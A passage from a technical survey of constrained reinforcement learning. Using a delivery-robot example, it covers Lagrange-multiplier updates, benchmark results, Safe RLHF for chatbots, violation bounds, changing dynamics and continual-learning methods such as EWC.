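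A multiplier that climbs steadily while the cost stays flat above the limit suggests that the limit is impossible to meet or that the agent has failed to learn a policy that meets it. Suppose the delivery robot has an impossible limit of 0.01 crashes per trip. Even if it always goes slow, its multiplier rises by 0.1 per trip at a step size of 10, and reaches 1,000 after 10,000 trips. If the designer then corrects the limit to 0.1, the robot will keep making only slow trips for about 1,200 more trips while the multiplier comes down.

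Capping the multiplier prevents this, but a cap that is too low disables the constraint. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets its cap by running already trained agents with fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. The cap is the last value before the agents' return drops to 75% or less of their unpenalized return. The resulting caps ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments. When these agents ran on the training tasks with an adjustable multiplier, its average peaked at less than half of the cap, so the cap was probably not too tight there. But the same rule would fail for the delivery robot. At a multiplier of 30, the robot always goes fast and keeps its full reward of 10, while at 100, the next value tested, it always goes slow and earns 4. The rule would therefore set the cap at 30, below the 33.3 needed to slow the robot down, and the robot would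 keep crashing on one trip in five.

Finally, the cost estimate may be out of date. If the robot estimates its crash rate from the last 100 trips and switches from always slow to always fast, it will typically make about 45 fast trips before the estimate passes 0.1 and the multiplier starts to rise. In the curves, the cost measured on fresh episodes crosses the limit well before the multiplier responds. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this with a multiplier that changes smoothly with the cost, even before a violation. It proves that delayed updates still converge under mild assumptions for policies stored as tables and trained with an entropy bonus.

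The choice of optimizer can also affect how the multiplier changes. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) updates the multiplier with Adam, a common optimizer that rescales its steps, so the first step is the same size whether the cost exceeds the limit by 1 or by 100.

### What the benchmarks found

Early comparisons of CPO with an ordinary multiplier gave conflicting results. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO held the cost close to the limit on tasks such as running in a circle without leaving a safe area, while the multiplier often over- or under-corrected. Two years later, Ray and colleagues found that the multiplier held the cost closer to the limit than CPO did in Safety Gym.

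The agents trained on 18 tasks, with three random seeds per task. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps. The table gives the results at the end of training as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's. TRPO is an older trust-region algorithm.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost over the whole of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
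| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

OpenAI described the Lagrangian methods as surprisingly better than CPO. Ray and colleagues blamed CPO's approximation errors and inferred that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a component of the original CPO that predicted failures and added them to the cost, and they tuned every algorithm by hand, so the comparison doesn't settle whether a constrained step is worse than a multiplier. The Lagrangian methods gave up a lot of reward to stay safe. On the six tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian approximately met the limit but earned almost no reward.

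Low reward under a limit may mean that the algorithm is poor or that the limit rules out higher reward. To tell these apart, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. They used 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to estimate the best reward at each level of cost. They then compared a well-chosen fixed multiplier, the ordinary update and PID control at two cost limits per task. The study took 2,480 training runs, with ten seeds for each setting.

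| Multiplier | Average cost within the limit | Highest reward among methods within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 9 of 16 settings | 2 settings |
| Ordinary update | 12 of 16 settings | 7 settings |
| PID | 9 of 16 settings | 6 settings |

In the remaining setting, no method met the limit. The ordinary update's misses were small, with an average cost of at most 27.75 against a limit of 25. PID's worst miss was much larger, with an average cost of 27.47 against a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best and that researchers should test several cost limits per task, because the ranking can change with the limit.

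That is weak evidence against PID control, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, with $K_P = K_I = 0.0001$ and no derivative term. With equal coefficients, the proportional term adds at most one extra round of the integral term, so this setting is close to an ordinary update with a very small step. If the excess stayed at 17.5, the multiplier would rise by only about 3 over the 1,750 rounds of training. Stooke and colleagues got their results with a $K_P$ hundreds of times larger than $K_I$.

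Other evidence on PID control is also mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, PID had a lower average cost (13.7 compared with 16.7), but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with at least 64 for the ordinary multiplier. An algorithm that adds the remaining budget to the state had an average cost of only 0.2, with slightly less reward.

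Averages over seeds also hide failures. On one running task with a cost limit of 400, training with the fixed multiplier gave an average cost of 284 but a standard deviation of 428, so some of the ten runs must have been far over the limit. Spoor and colleagues suggest that designers may want to train with a stricter limit than the one they need. *SHAPO* (2026) found a similar problem within runs, where standard algorithms reduced the average cost but did not consistently reduce the cost of the worst episodes. Its method, which makes policy updates more cautious, reduced both.

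### Language models

The same loop can train a chatbot. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to judge pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments, then used PPO with a multiplier to maximize the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%.

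The limit still applies to an average, here over prompts. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that a model can make up for harmful answers to some prompts by being overcautious on others. They instead penalize violations on each prompt, so a very safe answer to one no longer offsets a harmful answer to another.

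Other work avoids the loop of updating the policy and the multiplier in turn. Language-model training usually penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting point, and with that penalty, the best policy for each multiplier has an explicit formula. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024), Huang, Li and colleagues use this formula to calculate the best multiplier first, then train the model once.

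### Harm done while learning

All of these algorithms can break the limit during training. For problems small enough for tables, researchers can prove how much harm an agent will do before it has learned the dynamics. They usually measure two totals over $K$ episodes. The regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy that meets the limit, and the violation is the excess cost:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J^\star - J(\pi_k)\big), \qquad \text{Violation} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)\Big)$$

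Many algorithms, including those in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, rely on optimism. The agent assumes that an action it has rarely tried is as rewarding and as safe as the data allow. This leads it to try the action, and it uses the new data to correct its estimates. After $n$ tries, the error in an estimate is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. Adding up these errors over $K$ episodes gives about $2\sqrt{K}$, so total regret and total violation both grow as the square root of the number of episodes, while the average violation per episode shrinks toward zero.

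Suppose the delivery robot estimates crash rates with a margin of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the rates it observes match the true ones. An optimistic robot subtracts the margin from the observed rate. Until it has made 100 fast trips, its estimate for going fast is at most $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$, so it always goes fast and has about 10 more crashes than its limit allows. After 400 fast trips, the estimate is 0.15. If the robot still assumes slow trips are perfectly safe, it will go fast two-thirds of the time, and its true crash rate will be 0.14.

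*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can avoid violations altogether if it knows a strictly safe policy and that policy's cost from the start. The algorithm uses optimistic estimates of rewards and pessimistic estimates of costs. It follows the safe policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. After that, it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

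The delivery robot's safe policy is to always go slow, which has a crash rate of 0.02. The midpoint between that rate and the limit is 0.06, so with a margin of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the robot first makes about 625 slow trips to bring its pessimistic estimate down to 0.06. It has never gone fast, so it assumes that every fast trip ends in a crash, and it can go fast on only about 4% of trips while staying within the limit. After 100 fast trips and 1,300 slow ones, its pessimistic estimates are about 0.3 for fast trips and 0.048 for slow ones, so it can go fast on 21% of trips. This share continues to rise toward 4/9.

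With high probability, every policy the agent uses meets the limit, and the regret still grows only as $\sqrt{K}$. "Zero violation" refers to expected cost, so the robot still crashes. The safety also reduces reward. The regret bound is proportional to $1/(d - c_0)$, where $c_0$ is the cost of the safe policy, so it grows as that cost approaches the limit $d$. The margins in the proof are also much wider than $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a robot with one state, two actions, 100,000 planned trips and 99% confidence, the algorithm would make about 49,000 slow trips before trying a fast one.

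Liu and colleagues' second algorithm offers a weaker guarantee for an agent that knows only that a strictly safe policy exists and the cost of that policy. It uses a multiplier and tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$ in episode $k$. The agent may break the limit early on, but the total violation stays below a constant, however long the run. That constant can be large. For the same robot, it takes about 740,000 trips before the tightened limit is guaranteed to be achievable with the margin the proof needs. The total also allows slack in some episodes to offset violations in others.

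Both algorithms estimate the dynamics from all earlier episodes:

$$\hat P_k(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\text{times that } a \text{ in } s \text{ led to } s' \text{ in episodes } 1 \text{ to } k-1}{\text{times the agent took } a \text{ in } s \text{ in episodes } 1 \text{ to } k-1}$$

Liu and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities separately for each step of an episode, because they may differ from one step to the next. They call their model "non-stationary" for this reason, but each step's probabilities are the same in every episode. The proofs require the true probability to stay within the estimate's margin of error throughout the run. This margin shrinks with every new observation, on the assumption that all observations come from the same environment.

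Suppose the robot has crashed on 200 of 1,000 fast trips on a dry floor. The floor then gets wet, and the crash probability rises to 0.5. After 100 more fast trips and 50 more crashes, the robot's estimate of the crash probability is $250/1100 \approx 0.23$. With a margin of $1/\sqrt{n}$, its pessimistic estimate is only 0.26. The robot would need about 89,000 fast trips on the wet floor before the true probability was back within the margin.

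## What breaks when the dynamics change

On a dry floor, the delivery robot's best policy goes fast on 4 trips in 9 and crashes on 1 trip in 10, which is the limit. If the floor gets wet and the robot keeps this policy, its crash rate rises to $0.05 + 0.45 \times 4/9 = 0.25$, or 2.5 times the limit. A crash still counts as 1 and the limit is still 0.1. Only the transition probabilities have changed, but almost every step so far has depended on them.

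### Kinds of change

In episode $k$ of a non-stationary CMDP, the agent faces the problem

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_k(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c,k}(\pi) \le d_k,$$

where the dynamics, rewards and costs of that episode determine $J_k$ and $J_{c,k}$. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, use this form, in which each episode has its own best policy and its own best multiplier.

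Coursey and colleagues' definition also requires the current policy to respect the limits of every earlier task and to earn a reward on each of those tasks at most $\epsilon$ below that of the best policy for the task. These extra conditions rule out catastrophic forgetting, the loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones, but they can be impossible to meet. Without a moisture sensor, the robot has to use the same share of fast trips on both floors, and the limit on the wet floor allows at most 1 in 9. That share earns 4.67 per trip on the dry floor, compared with 6.67 for the best dry-floor policy. If $\epsilon$ is less than 2, no policy available to this robot satisfies the definition.

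The consequences depend on which part of the problem changes. Each row below makes one change to the dry-floor problem.

| Change | Best share of fast trips | Best multiplier | Expected cost under the old policy | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4/9 | 33.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dynamics: the floor gets wet | 1/9 | 13.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Cost: a crash counts as 2 | 1/6 | 16.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Limit: halved | 1/6 | 33.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

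The designer chooses the cost and the limit and can tell the agent when either changes, but the dynamics can change without anyone telling the agent, as when the floor under a robot gets wet.

A fixed limit can also become wrong when the dynamics change. Tomashevskiy's survey gives the example of a self-driving car with a limit of 40 miles per hour, set under test conditions. That speed can be dangerous on a highway, where other cars go faster, and off-road, where the car should go much slower. A limit on speed has this problem and a limit on crashes doesn't, because speed is only a stand-in for harm, and how much harm a given speed causes depends on the dynamics.

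Some changes need no response. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes virtual drift, where the agent observes new things but the right action in the same circumstances does not change, from real drift, where it does. For a robot with a camera, new paint on the floor would be virtual drift, while water on the floor would be real drift.

Coursey and colleagues study abrupt changes. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that every policy's performance varies smoothly over time, which excludes sudden damage to a robot. The method has to assume some limit on change, because past data can't be used to predict how a policy will perform if the environment can change arbitrarily.

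Gradual change in the dynamics does not guarantee gradual change in performance. Chandak and colleagues prove that if the next-state probabilities for any state and action change by at most $\epsilon_P$ in total between episodes, a fixed policy's return can change by up to

$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_P,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step and the rewards themselves stay the same. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\epsilon_P = 0.001$, this comes to 9.9, about a tenth of the largest possible return. Their appendix has an example that reaches the bound exactly. The same argument applies to costs, so in a long task, a change too small to notice at any one step could still take a policy over its limit.

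### Change that the agent causes

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes passive change, which comes only from outside, from active change, which the agent's past actions cause, and hybrid change, which combines the two. In its example, a robot earns a reward of 8 a day by walking and 10 by running, but running wears out its motors and lowers later rewards for both walking and running.

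Suppose each day of running reduces all later rewards by 1%. After 23 such days, a run earns 7.9, less than a walk earned on the first day. But a walk now earns only 6.3. An agent that tracks the best option for current conditions treats the wear as something its own actions don't cause, so it keeps running and makes the damage worse.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies environments whose dynamics and rewards depend on the policy in use. Its method repeatedly retrains the policy on the environment that the previous policy produced. Under suitable conditions, this converges to a "performatively stable" policy, one that is best for the environment it brings about. Another policy may still earn more in the environment that it would itself produce, and *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025)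 notes that earlier methods all converged to the stable policy. The environment may also take time to respond. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by making current conditions depend on earlier conditions as well as on the deployed policy.

Under a safety limit, repeated retraining can itself cause harm. Suppose fast trips leave oil on the floor, which a cleaner removes every night, and the crash probability of a fast trip is $0.2 + 0.3f$, where $f$ is the share of fast trips. The designer measures 0.2 on a clean floor and deploys the usual $f = 4/9$. The probability rises to 0.33, and the robot crashes on 16% of its trips, which is above the limit. Retraining with the new probability lowers the share of fast trips to 26%, which keeps crashes below the limit. Retraining again raises the share to 31%,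 which puts crashes slightly above it. The share eventually settles near 30%, but every other deployment before then breaks the limit.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) notes that work on non-stationary reinforcement learning typically assumes that the amount of change is bounded and does not depend on the policy.

### Which assumptions fail

The linear program fails because its flow equations contain the old transition probabilities. In the dry-floor solution, the robot goes fast on 4 trips in 9 and crashes on only one in ten, which no policy can achieve on a wet floor. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) lets rewards and costs change between episodes but keeps the dynamics fixed, so its flow equations stay valid.

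Pooling data from different floors produces estimates that match none of them. Suppose half of the robot's data for each speed come from a dry floor and half from a wet one. Its estimated crash probabilities are 0.35 for fast trips and 0.035 for slow ones, and the program's solution is to go fast on about 21% of trips. The crash rate is then 0.14 on the wet floor, which exceeds the limit, and 0.06 on the dry floor, which leaves much of the allowance unused. The average over the two floors is 0.1, so pooling would be harmless if only the average mattered and the future had the same mix of floors as the past.

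There is also no longer one obvious policy to compare the agent with. Dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each episode. An alternative is the best fixed policy in hindsight, which has to meet the limit only on average over the whole run. When the comparison is with the fixed policy, Stradi and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Mannor and colleagues showing that if the constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee that both regret and total violation grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

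The robot can illustrate why. Suppose it may crash 200 times in 2,000 trips, and the floor is dry for the first 1,000. Afterwards, one of two things happens:

- Someone lays rubber matting, and the robot never crashes again at either speed. Always going fast would then have met the limit, with 200 crashes, and earned 20,000.
- Conditions get so bad that even slow trips crash one time in ten. The second half then uses up at least 100 crashes, leaving at most 100 for the first.

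If the robot always goes fast in the first half, it ends up at least 100 crashes over its allowance under bad conditions. If it goes fast on only 4 trips in 9, its reward is 3,333 below the best possible when the matting arrives. Any share in between risks some of both losses. The first 1,000 trips look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can avoid this tradeoff. Doubling the length of the run doubles the losses.

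Guarantees must therefore weaken as the environment changes more, which is the idea behind the variation budgets in a later section. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), which studies problems with a single repeated choice, notes that some earlier methods may lose any useful bound on regret even when the constraints are only mildly adversarial.

The best multiplier also depends on the dynamics, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues mention in passing. For the robot, it falls from 33.3 on the dry floor to 13.3 on the wet one, even though the wet floor is more dangerous. The multiplier is the reward the robot gives up for each crash it avoids. Replacing a fast trip with a slow one gives up 6 in reward on either floor, but it prevents 0.18 expected crashes on the dry floor and 0.45 on the wet one, so the robot gives up less reward per crash avoided when the floor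 is wet. A designer who raises the penalty because conditions look worse would be moving it in the wrong direction.

Strict feasibility may also weaken or disappear. Always going slow leaves a margin of 0.08 below the limit on a dry floor but only 0.05 on a wet one, so the safe cap on the multiplier, calculated as before from the highest possible reward, rises from 75 to 120. Ding and Lavaei require that a policy with a margin of at least $\xi$ exist in every episode. The optimal multipliers then never exceed $H/\xi$ in episodes of $H$ steps with rewards of at most 1 per step. They warn that without such a margin, the multipliers may have no finite bound.

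If ice forms and even slow trips crash 15% of the time, no policy can meet the limit of 0.1. With a step size of 10, the multiplier rises by at least 0.5 per trip while the ice lasts.

### Policy lag and multiplier lag

After a change, the policy and the multiplier both need time to adjust, and the delays cause different problems.

Policy lag is how long the agent keeps using a policy suited to the old dynamics after they change. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, argues that many failures happen because the agent cannot recover safe behaviour soon enough, even if it would adapt eventually. This causes a burst of unsafe behaviour just after the change. In this view, safety depends on whether the agent can adapt as fast as the environment changes.

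Multiplier lag affects even an agent that immediately finds the best policy for the current floor and multiplier. Suppose a robot with this ability has been working on a wet floor with a multiplier of 13.3 and a step size of 10, and the floor dries. Going fast is now the best response to any multiplier below 33.3. Each fast trip causes an expected 0.1 crashes above the allowance, which raises the multiplier by 1, so the robot goes fast for 20 trips and causes an expected 2 crashes above its allowance.

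When the floor gets wet instead, the same robot is too cautious, and the danger for it comes when conditions improve. Its multiplier starts at 33.3 and falls by 0.5 on each slow trip, so it goes slow for 40 trips, though it could have gone fast on 1 in 9 of them.

A slower learner has both problems. Suppose the robot is on a dry floor with a multiplier of 33.3, and it keeps going fast on 4 trips in 9 for 50 trips after the floor gets wet. It exceeds its allowance by $50 \times 0.15 = 7.5$ crashes, and its multiplier climbs to 108.3. When the policy finally catches up, the robot goes slow for 190 trips while the multiplier comes down to 13.3. Over the whole 240 trips it has 22 expected crashes, 2 fewer than the limit allows. A report of the average crash rate would show no violation, despite a stretch of 50 trips at 2.5 times the limit. (A later section covers experiments that measure such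 spikes in trained agents.)

### A bound that survives

One guarantee remains, because it comes from the arithmetic of the dual update. Let $c_k$ be the cost that the agent feeds into the update in episode $k$. The update never lets the multiplier go below zero, and this can only make it larger than it would otherwise be:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(c_k - d_k)\big) \;\ge\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(c_k - d_k).$$

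Rearranging this and adding up $K$ episodes cancels all the multipliers except the first and the last:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (c_k - d_k) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{K+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta}.$$

The total excess cost is at most the rise in the multiplier divided by the step size. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this inequality as a step in proving their guarantee for a fixed environment. It does not depend on the dynamics, so it also holds when the floor changes, whether once, on every trip or in response to the robot. If the robot updates the multiplier using actual crashes, the inequality bounds the number of crashes in every run.

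For the robot on the drying floor, the multiplier rises by 20, which gives $20/10 = 2$ extra crashes. How fast the floor changes affects how concentrated the extra crashes are, but not their total. If the floor dried evenly over 1,000 trips and the multiplier kept pace with its best value, there would still be 2 extra crashes, but the crash rate would stay within about 0.002 of the limit on average.

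Dividing both sides by $K$ bounds the average excess per episode. If the multiplier stays bounded, this bound shrinks to zero as $K$ grows. Whether the multiplier stays bounded depends on the environment and the agent. A robot that always finds the best response to the current floor goes slow on both wet and dry floors once its multiplier passes 33.3, and one more fast trip can raise the multiplier to at most 34.3. If the multiplier starts from zero, the robot's total expected crashes never exceed its allowance by more than 3.43, however often the floor switches between wet and dry. On ice, the multiplier rises by 500 over 1,000 trips. The inequality still holds because it allows for 50 extra crashes, but the average excess stays at 0.05 per trip.

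Once the floor is dry again, the robot goes slow for another 625 trips, just as it does after a designer corrects an impossible limit. Capping the multiplier would shorten this period of excess caution, but the inequality would no longer hold, because costs above the limit can't raise a multiplier that is already at its cap.

The multiplier can stay bounded even when the policy is out of date. For example, a robot might learn on a dry floor to go fast when the multiplier is below 33.3 and slow when it is above. On a wet floor, the correct threshold is 13.3. But each fast trip there raises the multiplier by 4 and each slow trip lowers it by 0.5, so without relearning, the robot settles into one fast trip followed by eight slow ones, which is the best mixture for the wet floor.

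This works only because slowing down still reduces crashes. If busy carts kept running into slow robots, so that slow trips crashed 15% of the time and fast trips 5%, always going fast would meet the limit. But the old policy would go slow each time the multiplier rose, which would cause more crashes and raise the multiplier indefinitely. So the multiplier stays bounded only if some policy can meet the limit and the agent's response to a high multiplier lowers the cost.

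Even with a bounded multiplier, the inequality lets slack in some episodes cancel excess in others. Suppose the floor alternates between 20 dry trips and 40 wet ones, and the robot finds its best response immediately. If its multiplier is 13.4 at the start of a dry spell, it goes fast on all 20 dry trips and slow on all 40 wet ones, and the multiplier returns to 13.4. Each cycle has $4 + 2 = 6$ expected crashes in 60 trips, which is exactly the limit. But the expected crash rate in every dry spell is 0.2 per trip, twice the limit. Over 100 cycles, the long-run violation is zero, but the dry spells alone add up to 200 expected crashes above the limit.

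*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls these two totals soft and hard violation, and notes that hard violation can grow in proportion to the number of episodes even when soft violation is zero. Ding and Lavaei defend the soft measure for problems such as matching energy supply to demand, where long-run balance is enough. They also argue that an agent can't be expected to meet an unknown, changing constraint in every episode. Stradi and colleagues count only the excess, arguing that avoiding one collision does not "repair" an earlier crash.

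Either measure could be right for the robot. The limit already allows some crashes, so the choice depends on whether the robot may exceed it when the floor is dry if it crashes less when the floor is wet. A company that pays for repairs might accept this, since the total is the same and this schedule earns more than keeping to the limit on each floor separately. But someone who walks the corridor only when it is dry faces twice the intended risk.

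### Whether a larger state solves the problem

One could object that non-stationarity only reflects a badly chosen state. If the state includes the time, or whatever condition determines the dynamics, the transition probabilities no longer change, and everything proved about ordinary CMDPs applies again. Abel and colleagues define an environment as a function of the entire history, which already covers change over time. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the problem either as an environment whose parts depend on time or as a fixed world that the agent cannot fully see, and treats these views as complementary. The time-dependent view describes the agent's position, while the fixed-world view makes it easier to analyse whether learning converges.

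The objection is mathematically correct. It also helps in practice if the agent can observe the condition and each condition recurs often enough to learn from. A moisture sensor can give the robot both. However, the limit now covers the average over both floors. If half of the trips are wet, the best policy saves its fast trips for the dry floor, as in the shift with a known mopping time, and its crash rate on the dry floor is 0.15. To hold each floor to 0.1, the designer needs a separate cost and limit for each.

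Adding the time to the state works when the same schedule repeats, as it does in those shifts, because the robot can learn about trip six from every shift. In a single endless run, trip 1,001 happens only once. The robot has no earlier data for that state and never returns to it, so the margin of error on its estimates can't shrink.

Chandak, Shankar and colleagues accept that any source of change can be treated as an unobserved part of the state, which gives one large, stationary problem. But they argue that methods for learning from a single long run generally assume the agent can always revisit every state. A health service, for example, cannot revisit past years. The agent may also be unable to infer the hidden part of the state from what it observes. They give the example of a motor that degrades with no effect on performance until it breaks down.

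Their alternative is to assume that performance can change but the way it changes is fixed, so that past results are enough to forecast later ones. This assumption is weaker than requiring a stationary environment, but the failing motor still violates it, because its past performance gives no sign of the breakdown.

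## Testing safety over a sequence of changed tasks

When the dynamics change, the old policy of an agent that keeps learning may become unsafe. Training under the new dynamics may also overwrite safe behaviour that the agent will need if the old dynamics return. Most research on catastrophic forgetting has studied loss of reward rather than loss of safety, and Tomashevskiy's survey of safe continual learning does not cover forgetting.

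Coursey and colleagues built three benchmarks to study both problems together. In symbols, their definition from the previous section requires an agent working on task $\tau$ to solve

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi} \quad & V_{\pi}^{(\tau)}(s) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & V_{\pi}^{(j)}(s) \ge V_{\pi_j^*}^{(j)}(s) - \epsilon && \text{for every earlier task } j, \\
& V_{c,\pi}^{(j)}(s) \le d^{(j)} && \text{for every earlier task } j \text{ and for } j = \tau,
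\end{aligned}
$$

from every state $s$. Here $V^{(j)}$ and $V_c^{(j)}$ are the expected reward and cost on task $j$, and $\pi_j^*$ is the best policy the agent found for that task.

### The benchmarks

All three benchmarks are simulations that return to earlier tasks:

- **Damaged HalfCheetah Velocity.** A two-legged runner earns reward for speed, with a cost of 1 for each step above 3.21 metres per second. It runs intact, without its back leg, intact, without its front leg, without its back leg, intact, without its front leg and intact again, for a million steps each time.
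- **Damaged Ant Velocity.** A four-legged robot loses its two back legs or its two front legs in the same order, with a limit of 2.62 metres per second.
- **Safe Continual World.** A robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence, with two million steps per task. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost at each step is its tilt in degrees, or 90 if it has fallen over.

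Coursey and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds and assumed that the agent knows when the task changes. They report the average reward over the last 20 episodes of each task, and the total cost accumulated while training on a task divided by the number of visits to it. Forgetting is the reward at the end of one visit minus the reward at the start of the next. Normalised forgetting divides this by the difference between the initial and final rewards. Safe Continual World uses the success rate instead of reward.

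The definition requires an agent to keep meeting the cost limits on earlier tasks, but none of these measures shows whether it does. The forgetting measure leaves out cost, and total cost covers only the task in progress. Total cost also can't be compared directly with the limit of 25 that the constrained algorithms used, so it can be used to rank the algorithms but not to tell which of them met the limit.

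### Elastic weight consolidation

Two of the tested algorithms are new, and both build on elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced as a way to keep old skills in a single network. The idea is to make the weights that matter most for an old task hard to change. With a policy network, it works like this:

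1. Train on task A and save the final weights $\theta_A^*$.
2. Run the trained policy on task A and record $N$ pairs of states and actions.
3. Estimate the importance of each weight, known as its Fisher information, from how strongly it affects the probabilities of the recorded actions:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_A^*}(a_n \mid s_n) \right)^2$$

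4. Train on task B with a penalty for moving the important weights. If $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the usual training loss and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\zeta}{2} \sum_i F_i \,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*)^2.$$

5. After task B, save its weights and importances too, and add a second penalty when training on task C.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie the weights to their old values, with stiffer springs on the important weights. The method relies on large networks having many weight settings that solve a task, so a good solution for task B probably lies close to the one for task A.

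Suppose the delivery robot gets a moisture sensor that reads $m = 0$ on a dry floor and $m = 1$ on a wet one. The robot goes fast with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(u + vm)})$, where the weights $u$ and $v$ start at zero. Training on either floor finds the right share of fast trips for it. If the robot learns on the dry floor first, $u$ becomes −0.22, which gives the correct share of 4/9. The weight $v$ has no effect when $m = 0$, so its importance is zero.

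The wet floor then requires $u + v = -2.08$. Ordinary training lowers both weights equally, so when the floor dries again, the robot goes fast on only 24% of its trips. With a strong EWC penalty, $u$ stays the same and $v$ falls to −1.86, so the robot has the right policy for both floors.

The opposite order, wet floor then dry, is more dangerous. After the robot learns on the wet floor, both weights are −1.04 and both are important. Ordinary training on the dry floor then raises $u$ to −0.22 and leaves $v$ unchanged. The next time the floor gets wet, the robot goes fast on 22% of its trips and crashes on 15%, which is 1.5 times the limit it met before training on the dry floor.

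A strong EWC penalty prevents this by holding $u$ near −1.04, but the robot then goes fast on only 26% of its dry trips. Raising $u$ and lowering $v$ together would work on both floors. EWC doesn't find this solution because it treats each weight separately and penalises both changes.

### Two versions that take cost into account

Plain EWC preserves whatever the agent learned, including unsafe behavior. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) proposed Safe EWC, which trains with EWC on the reward $r - \beta c$. The penalty is fixed, with no multiplier update and no cost limit. The paper set $\beta$ to 5 by dividing the highest reward by the highest cost from PPO with EWC.

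That penalty is large enough for the cheetah. Its reward at each step is its speed minus a small amount for large movements, so breaking the speed limit increases the penalised reward only above about 8.2 metres per second. The 2026 paper kept $\beta = 5$ in all three benchmarks, although cost has different units in Safe Continual World, where each step with the mug on its side subtracts 450 from the reward.

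The other version, Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC), changes the importance estimate instead of the reward. It multiplies the term for each recorded step $n$ in the sum for $F_i$ by $1/(1 + c_n)$, where $c_n$ is the cost of that step. This makes weights linked to high-cost behaviour easier to change, while those linked to low-cost behaviour stay protected.

### What the agents did

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah: final reward | HalfCheetah: normalised forgetting | HalfCheetah: total cost (± standard deviation) | Continual World: success | Continual World: total cost |
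|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 ± 453 | 12% | 55,758 |
| PPO with PID control | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 ± 281 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 | 14% | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 | 79% | 126,259 |

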